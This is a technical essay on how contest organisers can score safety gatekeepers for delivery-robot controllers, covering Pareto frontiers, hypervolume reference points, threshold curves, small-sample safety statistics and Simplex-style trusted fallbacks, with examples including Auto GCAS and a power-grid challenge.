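Organisers who cannot agree how many deliveries make up for a collision can keep S and P separate, and compare two entries only when they don't have to weight one score against the other. One entry dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the entries that no other entry dominates. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, point out that the best choice from a frontier depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

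In the delivery contest, Always-fallback dominates Block-all because both have an S of 1.00 and Always-fallback has the higher P. S falls and P rises at each step from Always-fallback to Careful, then Permissive, then Allow-all, so none of these four dominates another and they form the frontier.

Two of the four entries on the frontier needed no skill. Allow-all is there because no other entry has a P of 1.00, and Always-fallback is there because no active entry matches its perfect safety. An active gatekeeper can remove Always-fallback from the frontier only by having no violations in the test. If Careful's makers cut its true violation rate to one in 2,000 episodes, it would have a 61% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a violation and therefore dominating Always-fallback.

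Getting onto the frontier is also easy. Mixed, which randomly combines Careful and the fallback controller, would be on it because none of the five entries dominates it. Mixed's makers could submit ten such mixtures in different proportions, and all ten would have expected scores on the frontier.

Random mixtures do give organisers a useful baseline, however, because mixing Always-fallback and Allow-all requires no ability to recognise danger. At an S of 0.99, such a mixture has a P of 0.32, while Careful has a P of 0.80. At an S of 0.95, the mixture has a P of 0.42, while Permissive has a P of 0.92. Careful and Permissive are both far above the no-skill line, which runs from Always-fallback to Allow-all.

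### Hypervolume and the reference point

Hypervolume turns a frontier into a number. The organisers choose a reference point (s₀, p₀) on the safety-performance plot. An entry covers the rectangle between that point and its own scores, with area

(S − s₀) × (P − p₀),

provided that it beats the reference point on both scores. Otherwise its area is zero. The hypervolume of several entries is the area that their rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once.

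| Entry | Area from (0, 0) | Area from (0.90, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Block-all | 0 | 0 |
| Always-fallback | 0.300 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.792 | 0.045 |
| Permissive | 0.874 | 0.031 |
| Allow-all | 0.700 | 0 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the area is S × P, so Permissive wins, as it did when the organisers multiplied the scores. With the reference point at (0.90, 0.30), Careful wins. Always-fallback and Allow-all, the two ends of the frontier, score zero because Always-fallback does not beat the reference point on performance and Allow-all falls short of it on safety.

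A scoring program has to check the proviso explicitly. An entry with an S of 0.50 and a P of 0 is worse than (0.90, 0.30) on both scores, but multiplying the two negative differences gives 0.12, which would beat Careful.

The reference point sets an exchange rate between collisions and deliveries, much as a weight does. For an entry with Careful's scores, one more collision cancels the gain from (P − p₀) ÷ (S − s₀) more deliveries. That is 0.8 deliveries when the reference point is (0, 0) and 5.6 when it is (0.90, 0.30). If the organisers moved the reference point to (0.99, 0), Always-fallback would win, because it would be the only entry with any area. Hypervolume therefore has the same difficulty as a weighted sum, but the value judgement is harder to see.

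Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have repeatedly found that the choice of reference point can change which set of solutions ranks higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example with two sets, P and Q, in which lower scores are better. P covers more area from the reference point (11, 9), by 44 to 40, but Q covers more from (10, 11), by 49 to 48. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests making use of this sensitivity by choosing a reference point far from the solutions when extreme ones are wanted, because a distant point favours them. In a gatekeeper contest, the extremes are the entries that block everything or nothing, so the organisers have reason to choose a close point.

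A common convention is to calculate the reference point from the results instead of choosing it. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it beyond the worst score on each measure by one-tenth of the range of scores on the frontier. For the delivery contest, this gives (0.67, 0.23), and Permissive narrowly beats Careful, by 0.193 to 0.182. But if Allow-all withdrew, the range of safety scores would shrink, the reference point would move to about (0.945, 0.24), and Careful would win by 0.025 to 0.003. A team could change the winner by submitting or withdrawing an entry that had no chance of winning, so the organisers should fix the point before the contest.

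Hypervolume can also measure what each entry adds to the others. Guerreiro and colleagues define an entry's contribution as the area that would be lost if it were removed. With (0, 0) as the reference point, Always-fallback contributes 0.003, Careful 0.020, Permissive 0.030 and Allow-all 0.056. Allow-all guards nothing, but it contributes the most because it has no close neighbour on the plot. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the general criticism that an extreme solution can add a large area even if no user wants it, while a valuable solution close to others adds very little. The guide also objects that the area doesn't correspond to anything a user cares about, and it recommends measuring how useful the solutions are to the people who will choose among them.

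According to Guerreiro and colleagues, measures based on hypervolume are the only ones known to guarantee that a set of entries scores higher than any set it dominates. This helps when each competitor submits many solutions, which gatekeeper teams can do with little extra work.

### One gatekeeper, many thresholds

Many gatekeepers estimate how risky each proposed action is and block it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A team can therefore submit its gatekeeper with a range of thresholds, and the organisers can plot S and P for each. If the fallback controller takes over whenever an action is blocked, the lowest threshold reproduces Always-fallback, the highest reproduces Allow-all, and the points in between form a curve.

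Comparing entries by their Pareto frontier removes most of the advantage of inactivity. Every team's curve has the same two ends, so no team gains by submitting one of them. The contest then depends on how much performance each gatekeeper keeps at a given level of safety.

The organisers can announce a few safety levels in advance and compare the curves at each one. The next table compares two invented gatekeepers, North and South, in this way and includes the no-skill line.

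| Safety level | North's P | South's P | No-skill mixture's P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The curves cross between 0.99 and 0.95. North is better for an operator who can accept at most one collision in 100 episodes, and South is better for one who can accept up to five. Neither gatekeeper is better overall, which a test at a single threshold would not have shown. An average over the four levels would put North ahead by about 0.02, but the organisers could reverse the order by replacing the strictest level with a more lenient one.

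A team's curve may have no point at the chosen level of S. Suppose one threshold gives an S of 0.996 and a P of 0.70, and the next gives an S of 0.98 and a P of 0.86. Using the second threshold in a random 37.5% of episodes, and the first in the rest, gives an S of 0.99 and a P of 0.76. Mixing does no harm here because it only adds points between those already on the team's own curve.

Teams should choose their thresholds on practice episodes, and the organisers should measure S and P on new ones. If a team tried 50 thresholds on the final test and kept the best, its safety score would partly reflect luck. The organisers also have to run every threshold live, since each block changes what the controller proposes next. Testing four thresholds therefore takes about four times as many episodes as testing one.

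### The exploding bandit

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested several gatekeepers, which they call guardrails, over a range of thresholds and recorded both harm and reward. Their task was a bandit, a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward.

The game has ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but not which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the researchers count as a death. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a business where profit conflicts with safety.

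The agent does not know which of 1,024 possible lists is the hidden one. It starts by treating them all as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each reward. A guardrail uses these probabilities to estimate the chance that an arm will cause an explosion, and blocks the arm if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of making the estimate:

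- The posterior predictive guardrail averages the danger over all the possible lists, weighted by their probability.
- The guardrail from their Proposition 4.5 uses the highest danger that any sufficiently plausible list implies. A parameter α determines which lists are plausible enough.
- The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 finds the list for which probability times danger is highest, and uses the danger under that list.
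- The "cheating" guardrail knows the true list.

The posterior predictive guardrail and the Proposition 3.3 guardrail can disagree about the same arm. Suppose only three lists remain possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the arm's chance of exploding under them is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.081, so the posterior predictive guardrail allows the arm when C is 0.1. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail uses the third list, because 0.1 × 0.60 is the largest of the three products, and blocks the arm because 0.60 is above C.

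The Proposition 4.5 guardrail could allow or block the arm, depending on α. It goes through the lists from most to least probable and keeps a list if its probability is at least α times the running total of probabilities, including its own. With α at 0.2, it drops the third list (0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0), so the highest remaining danger is 0.05 and it allows the arm. With α at 0.05, it keeps the third list and blocks the arm.

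The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. When α was close to 0, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. This happened even at the higher values of C, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was similarly cautious. A contest that counted only deaths would rank these settings near the top.

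When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. A curve of safety against performance can therefore bend back at its permissive end, where a stricter setting improves both.

With α in the middle of its range, this guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at small values of C but many at larger ones, where it also generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

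Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when the threshold C was 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, C would have to be about 0.0004. Organisers should compare gatekeepers at equal measured safety, because the same threshold can produce very different levels of safety in different gatekeepers.

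The experiment also shows how much a guarantee can restrict an agent. Proposition 4.5 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate never falls below the true danger, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true list. With 1,024 equally likely lists and δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true 50% chance of exploding and overestimated the danger of safer arms. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that an agent could learn which actions are harmless from a mentor's demonstrations.

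### Frontiers in safe reinforcement learning

Several recent studies of safe reinforcement learning plot similar curves by varying the limit on a controller's total violations. Many methods in this field penalize violations and increase the penalty during training while the total is over the limit. A lower limit should therefore produce a safer but less productive controller.

Tomilin and colleagues trained one of these methods, PPO-Lagrangian, with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on their simulated robot tasks. It adapted to the limit in every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. A contest that tested only the middle limit would not show how much reward the method would lose if it were made safer.

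*SHAPO* (2026) uses a frontier of reward against cost to test a change to existing methods. The researchers varied the starting penalty on violations in one method, with and without the change, and got a better frontier with it. They also looked at the worst episodes, which average cost can hide. On two walking tasks, the original methods lowered the average cost, but only the modified ones consistently reduced the number of high-cost episodes.

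Varying a method's safety limit does not always produce a usable frontier. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports training an older method with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of a task called FormulaOne, to test whether a new controller beat the older method's whole frontier or merely matched the older method with a tighter limit. Tightening the limit only made the violation larger, so there was no usable frontier for the comparison. Each limit had a single training run, so chance may have affected the result. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two training runs, and 22% with five.

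In some domains, organisers can calculate the zero-violation end of the true frontier. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) uses industrial planning problems that standard optimisation software can solve exactly while obeying every constraint. The solution gives the highest reward possible without violations, so a reader can tell whether a controller's low reward reflects excessive caution or a hard problem.

### How many episodes a safety claim needs

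Every point on these plots is an estimate, and safety is harder to estimate than performance because violations are rare. If an entry's true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an entry completes n episodes without a violation, one can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero for new kinds of keyhole surgery, and gave it for samples of more than 30. Claiming a violation rate below 1% requires 300 episodes without a violation, and claiming one below 0.1% requires 3,000.

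Many tests are much smaller. SafeOR-Gym compares controllers by their averages over ten evaluation episodes. That may be enough to compare typical costs, but ten episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) show that a small test can reveal a lot about performance but little about safety. They asked a language-model agent to reconfigure a simulated computer network that already served other customers. In one version, the agent typed raw commands, and in another it filled in a structured request that software carried out and checked. On a task with five changes to a customer's network, the agent failed all six runs with raw commands and completed all six with structured requests. No run in either version damaged another customer's service.

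Both versions faced the same six starting situations, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. If the versions were equally good, the chance that all six differences would favour the same one would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Six runs were therefore enough to show a difference in performance. Neither version caused damage in any run, so there were no safety differences to count, and six clean runs are consistent with a damage rate of up to 39%. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the clean record partly to agents that gave up instead of causing damage, and partly to the network's design, which kept customers apart. They estimate that showing a damage rate below 1% would take a few hundred runs per version. Showing that a version meets their eventual target of one damaging run in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs.

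These numbers favour inactive entries when safety scores are close. Suppose Always-fallback and an active gatekeeper drive the same 300 episodes, and only the active one has a collision. Ranking on S puts Always-fallback first, although one collision is no evidence of a real difference. If Always-fallback had no collisions, the active gatekeeper would need at least six for the difference to be statistically significant under the paired test that Bracciale and colleagues used. Careful's ten collisions in 1,000 episodes are enough for significance, but a much better gatekeeper would still rank below Always-fallback because of noise.

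A rule that requires proof of safety can have the same effect. Suppose an entry qualifies only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its violation rate is below 1%. The table below gives the chance that an entry qualifies.

| Episodes | Violations allowed | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | Over 99% | 100% |
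| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | Over 99% | 100% |

All three entries have true violation rates that meet the standard. In the shortest test, the entry with a true rate of 0.5% usually fails, while Block-all always passes. Longer tests largely remove this disadvantage because the rule then allows a few violations, whereas a ranking on S alone never allows any.

Organisers should also apply the same formula to all entries. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people apply the rule of three to options with no recorded events and a different method to the rest, which makes the comparison incoherent. For example, an entry with no collisions in 300 episodes has an upper limit of 1%, and one with a single collision has an observed rate of 0.33%. Comparing those two numbers makes the collision-free entry look worse, but their upper limits are 1% and about 1.6% respectively.

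A large field of entries also makes it more likely that some gatekeeper has a clean record by chance. A gatekeeper with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of 300 clean episodes. But if 20 teams submit such gatekeepers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 63%. The same problem arises if one team submits 20 thresholds, although the results would then be less independent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this need to allow for many simultaneous claims in fields such as safety certification. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of entries. With 20 entries, each would then need about 600 clean episodes to support a claim that its violation rate is below 1%.

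### A frontier or a winner

Organisers rarely know what every user needs, which is a reason to publish the frontier without naming a winner. A town with crowded pavements might choose Careful, a warehouse with few pedestrians might choose Permissive, and a hospital might decide that the fallback controller is good enough. Ranking by a single score would make the same choice for all three. A published curve also remains useful if opinions about risk change, and it shows developers where no good gatekeeper exists yet. These are strong reasons when the aim is research and there is no prize money to award.

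If the organisers of a prize contest divided the money equally among the entries on the frontier, the makers of Always-fallback and Allow-all would receive half of it. A team that added ten mixtures of Careful and the fallback controller would hold ten of the 14 places on the frontier and receive 71% of the money. A jury could instead pick a winner from the frontier, but it would be choosing how to weight safety against performance after seeing which entrants that weighting favours. Entrants would also have to guess the jury's preferences while building their gatekeepers.

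Organisers can do both by publishing every curve and awarding prizes at safety levels they announce beforehand. If they gave one prize for the highest P at an S of at least 0.99 and another for the highest P at an S of at least 0.95, Careful would win one and Permissive the other. A mixture could win only by outperforming every other entry at one of those levels. Choosing the levels is still a value judgement, but it is an explicit one that entrants can build towards and the public can dispute before the contest. The organisers should also check that an active gatekeeper can reach each level, because otherwise Always-fallback will win that level's prize.

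## A fallback controller supplied by the organisers

Always-fallback does well under many scoring rules because it gets credit for every parcel the fallback controller delivers. The organisers can remove that credit by giving every team the same fallback controller, treating every block as a handover to it, and scoring only what each gatekeeper adds. Engineers have paired trusted and untrusted controllers for decades, so they know a lot about how to switch between them and what can go wrong.

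### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a complex controller and a trusted fallback. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Suppose, for example, that a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. The company can run the program, check the output, and use a slow but proven method such as bubble sort if the check fails. The final list is then correct whatever the fast program does. Bubble sort also sets the system's minimum speed, so replacing it with a faster proven method improves the worst case.

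A robot cannot undo a collision, so a physical system has to switch to its fallback controller before anything goes wrong. Engineers call this runtime assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the switching mechanism must keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, keep each command close to the main controller's own. It treats the main controller as a black box, so a more complex controller does not make the system harder to prove safe. The approach therefore suits an untrusted neural network.

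The fallback needs a safe condition to bring the system to. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. The designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. A "latched" system stays with the fallback until it meets a set release condition, while an "unlatched" one switches back as soon as the system is in a safe state again. In the delivery contest, latching until the end of the episode would make a single needless block greatly reduce performance. Without latching, control might keep switching back and forth between the two controllers at a busy corner.

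### The gatekeeper algorithm

The algorithm named gatekeeper decides when to switch by simulating the future. Kim and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Simulate the main controller's plan for T seconds, followed by the fallback for a fixed time.
2. Accept T if the simulated path contains no violation and ends in a state where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. Start with the longest T allowed and work down until one passes. This is the latest safe switching time, T*.
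4. If T* is above zero, let the main controller act. Otherwise, hand over to the fallback now.
5. Until the next search, count T* down as time passes, and hand over if it reaches zero.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a kerb and needs four seconds to cross the road. Its fallback stops it where it is, and the only safe places to stop are the two pavements. Switching after one, two or three seconds fails because it would leave the robot in the road, while switching after four would leave it on the far pavement. If the robot's planned path is clear for six seconds but would then hit a pedestrian, T* is just under six seconds and the robot may cross. If a car will arrive in three seconds, only T = 0 passes, so the robot waits.

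An older algorithm, model predictive shielding, checks only one switching time, the next update. With updates every tenth of a second, it would check whether the robot could safely stop just after leaving the kerb. This check would always fail, so the robot would never cross, even on an empty road.

The simulated path only needs to be a few seconds long. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that a path which passes the check is safe for all future time, because the fallback can hold the system in its final safe region. This assumes the simulation is accurate. The algorithm also needs the controller's plan for several seconds ahead, whereas the gatekeepers in the delivery contest see only the next action. To allow this method, organisers would have to make the controller publish its plans or give gatekeepers a copy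 of it to run.

### One fallback, three switching rules

Kim and colleagues compared the gatekeeper algorithm with shielding and with backup control barrier functions, which adjust each command just enough to keep the system in states from which the fallback could still rescue it. All three methods used the same main controller and the same fallback, so any difference in results came from the method. Contest entries would also share a fallback if the organisers supplied one.

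In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could shelter. An obstacle as wide as the hallway kept sweeping through at twice the robot's top speed. The main controller drove straight for the goal, and the fallback drove to the pocket and stayed there. The gatekeeper algorithm looked up to ten seconds ahead.

In the other simulation, a car drove along a clear motorway lane. The fallback moved it to an empty lane further across, but another vehicle was in the lane between. The table shows averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

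| Scenario | Method | Time with the main controller's command unchanged | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Control barrier functions | 28.8% | No |
| Hallway | Shielding | 55.3% | No |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper algorithm | 87.5% | Yes |
| Motorway | Control barrier functions | 60.8% | Yes |
| Motorway | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes |
| Motorway | Gatekeeper algorithm | 100% | Yes |

In the hallway, the two older methods retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. They stayed safe but never reached the goal, so scoring safety alone would not have distinguished them from the gatekeeper algorithm. On the motorway, all three methods reached the goal, but the older two made unnecessary lane changes, which a completion score would not have measured.

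Kim and colleagues ran only five trials per scenario, in simulations that illustrate the weakness they wanted to explain. One of them, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop the gatekeeper algorithm. But they also prove that whenever both methods run a fresh check at the same time, the gatekeeper algorithm accepts every state that shielding accepts.

The advantage depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. A robot that looked only three seconds ahead could not cross the road, which takes four seconds, and would wait at the kerb as it would with shielding. Looking further ahead takes more computation, although checking all the switching times in parallel cut the average computation time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

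### Scoring the gain over the fallback

Suppose the organisers of the delivery contest supply the slow fallback controller and rule that every block hands the robot to it. Block-all then hands over at every step instead of leaving the robot parked, so it becomes the same entry as Always-fallback, with an S of 1.00 and a P of 0.30. The organisers can find this score in advance by running the fallback controller themselves.

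This does not solve the problem by itself, since a ranking on S would still put the inactive entry first. But the organisers can now subtract the fallback's contribution. If F is the fallback controller's own performance score, an entry's gain is

G = (P − F) ÷ (1 − F).

A gain of 0 means the gatekeeper added nothing to the fallback, and a gain of 1 means it kept all of the unguarded controller's performance. The gains below assume that the other entries keep their earlier scores.

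| Entry | S | P | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all and Always-fallback | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Permissive | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Allow-all | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 |

A gatekeeper can also have a negative gain. If it switched back and forth so often that the robot delivered only 200 parcels in 1,000 episodes, its gain would be −0.14.

Allow-all has the highest gain and 300 collisions, so the organisers need a separate safety condition. Careful wins if they require an S of at least 0.99, and Permissive wins if they require 0.95. Multiplying the gain by S would not be enough, because Allow-all would score 0.70, almost as high as Careful's 0.71. Permissive would win with 0.84.

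Among entries that meet the safety condition, ranking by gain gives the same order as ranking by P, because G rises whenever P does. The benefit of using gain is that zero represents the fallback controller's performance. If the organisers required an S of 0.999, only the inactive entry would qualify, and it would win a ranking by P. If winners also needed a positive gain, nobody would win. Mixed, which runs Careful in 40% of episodes and the fallback controller in the rest, has a gain of 0.29, or 40% of Careful's.

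Luck could still give an inactive entry a small positive gain if the organisers measured F on different episodes from the entry's. They can prevent this by running the fallback controller on the same episodes, with the same orders and random events, so that an inactive entry's gain is exactly zero.

### When the fallback is good

The choice of fallback can change the scores a great deal. Suppose the organisers supply a better one, with an F of 0.78. If Careful's P stays at 0.80, its gain falls from 0.71 to

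(0.80 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.09.

With the better fallback, Careful adds only 20 parcels per 1,000 episodes, about the difference that chance alone would often produce between two separate tests. It still has ten collisions, so it delivers two extra parcels per collision, down from 50 with the slow fallback. Most towns would do better to use the fallback controller all the time, so Careful's low gain is a fair result.

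Careful's P might not stay at 0.80, however, because Careful also hands work to the better fallback whenever it blocks. Suppose its only losses come from the work it hands over, and the fallback does this work at its usual rate. Careful's P of 0.80 with the slow fallback then means that it hands over about 29% of the work, since 1 − 0.29 × 0.70 is about 0.80. With the better fallback, its P would rise to about 0.94 and its gain would stay at 0.71. Under these assumptions, the gain is the share of the work that the gatekeeper leaves to the main controller.

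The gain would fall towards 0.09 if Careful lost its time in other ways, such as constant switching. Organisers can find out which case applies by running each entry with two different fallbacks instead of calculating its new gain from its old P.

A better fallback can also change how the entries rank. At the kerb, the gatekeeper algorithm beats shielding because the fallback can only stop the robot where it is. If the fallback could drive to the nearest pavement, shielding would also let the robot cross an empty road, and the difference between the two methods would disappear.

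Agrawal and Panagou show more generally how the fallback limits performance. They penalise departures from the main controller's plan and prove that the penalty for the gatekeeper algorithm's path exceeds that of the best safe path by at most B, the penalty that builds up after the switch to the fallback. If each second of departure adds one point, and the algorithm plans ten seconds ahead and switches after six, B is at most four points. If the fallback's manoeuvre also has the lowest possible penalty, and the switching time minimises the penalty, the algorithm finds the best safe path. With a poor fallback, even the best switching time may result in a large penalty.

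A weak mandatory fallback would make the gatekeepers look more useful than they are, because an operator would use the best trusted controller available. Organisers might still be tempted to supply one because it leaves entrants more room to improve. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that the organisers of a 2022 power-grid contest held back their best controller for this reason and gave entrants a reasonably good one to start from. That was sensible because the controller was part of a starting kit, not a mandatory fallback.

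### Learning to Run a Power Network

That power-grid contest, Learning to Run a Power Network, already scores entries by how much they improve on inaction. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted over 300 participants. Entrants built complete controllers, called agents, for a simulated grid. An agent could change how the power lines were connected or how much the power stations produced. The run ended in a blackout as soon as any customer lost power.

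The organisers tested each agent on 24 scenarios, each covering a week in five-minute steps. They calculated its operating costs and converted them to a scale with four fixed points:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| Same as an agent that does nothing | 0 |
| Whole week without a blackout | 80 |
| Whole week, with energy losses also minimised | 100 |

An inactive agent therefore scored zero in every scenario, and one that made matters worse scored below zero. An agent that used more than 30 minutes of computing time scored −100, so entrants could not gain by stalling. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the same scale.

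The contest had two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A team from Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of 46.89 for second place. In the other, agents had to cope with unfamiliar mixtures of renewable and conventional power. Baidu won again with 51.06, narrowly ahead of 49.32 and 49.26. The organisers' rule-based controller scored about 25. Nobody earned any of the last 20 points, which were for reducing energy losses, so the practical maximum was 80.

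Good agents in this contest were inactive most of the time. All the leading teams used rules such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit. When the three best agents in the first track did act, they usually changed one substation and then did nothing again. A required minimum number of actions would have penalised them. Scoring agents relative to the do-nothing agent let them wait without penalty and rewarded them for acting when it mattered.

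Marot and colleagues also found a weakness in the scale. An agent could lose up to 20 points for failing only a few steps earlier than the do-nothing agent. If a scenario starts so badly that the do-nothing agent lasts only 15 steps, the 100 points between an immediate blackout and the do-nothing score cover just those 15 steps. An agent that fails three steps earlier then loses 20 points, assuming the score changes evenly.

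The gain formula has the same weakness when the fallback is already good, because 1 − F is then small. Suppose half the delivery contest's episodes take place in a quiet district and half in a busy one, and the organisers average the two districts' gains.

| Entry | P in quiet district | P in busy district | Average P | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
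| East | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.42 |
| West | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.665 | 0.58 |

East delivers more parcels, but West wins easily because its small advantage in the quiet district counts for so much. The organisers can avoid this by averaging P over all episodes and then calculating the gain once. East would then win by 0.35 to 0.33.

### A fallback that must not interfere

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one of the best-known fallback controllers in regular use. The pilot corresponds to the untrusted controller. The system compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a 5g climb and then returns control to the pilot.

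In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks third. The first requirement forbids the system to lose control of the aircraft or endanger the pilot. The second requires it to stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or flies in close formation, and to act only when a collision would otherwise follow.

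The list makes sense only if a system has to meet all three requirements. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would prevent collisions but fail the second requirement, which is not to interfere. If the requirements were simply ranked in order, a system that never activated would beat every working system on the first two, because it would do no harm and never interfere. The second and third requirements are compatible because an activation that prevents a crash does not count as interference.

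The most famous rescue by Auto GCAS shows how late the system acts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recounts that a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At 12,500 feet, the instructor first radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over near 9,000 feet, at about the time of the third call, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Acting at the first call would have left more room, but a system that acted that early would also interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose.

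Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If the recoveries were independent, the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 0.2% under test conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. These figures don't measure how often the system has interrupted a pilot needlessly, which we would need to know to judge the second requirement.

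Other forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon have it too.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes, but the same arrangement can supervise a computer instead of a pilot. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes safety filters on an experimental F-16, such supervision is crucial as AI becomes more common in flight systems.

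Contest organisers could test for interference in the same way. They could include episodes in which the controller does something that looks alarming but is safe, such as driving fast towards a wall and turning in good time, and count every handover.

### Handing over too late

The fallback controller's perfect record comes from episodes that it drove from the start, so it does not show that the fallback can rescue a robot from every situation the neural network gets into. No controller can stop in time if the robot is half a metre from a child and moving at 2 metres per second. In other situations, a skilful driver could swerve to safety, but the supplied fallback only brakes. A gatekeeper therefore has to hand over control while the fallback can still prevent a collision by braking.

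An entry that always uses the fallback never has to hand over control, because it never lets the network drive. To make the contest fair to entries that do use the network, the organisers should give teams the fallback's code so that they can simulate a handover before committing to it. They should also test the fallback from situations the network has created, and publish the results.

Collisions should count against an entry whichever controller is driving. If the organisers excused collisions under the fallback, a gatekeeper could let the network drive until just before each crash and then hand over. It would have an S of 1.00 and a P close to 1, with as many collisions as Allow-all.

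A handover that is normally early enough can come too late if the robot has a fault. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may fail after a physical fault, because the fault can change how the system responds and make the original design unsuitable. If worn brakes halved the delivery robot's deceleration, its stopping distance at 2 metres per second would double from one metre to two, and it would hit an obstacle if the gatekeeper handed over one metre away. Wang and colleagues' remedy, RSimplex, adds a monitor for such changes and uses controllers that can tolerate faults. Contest organisers who include faults in their episodes should first check that the supplied fallback can handle them. Otherwise, the contest will test the organisers' controller as much as the entries.

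### Letting teams design the fallback

A shared fallback also prevents the contest from measuring how well teams design their own. In the sorting example, a team could improve the system without touching the switch by replacing bubble sort with a faster proven method. A delivery team might design a fallback that pulls over instead of stopping in the road, but it would get no credit if the organisers' fallback were compulsory.

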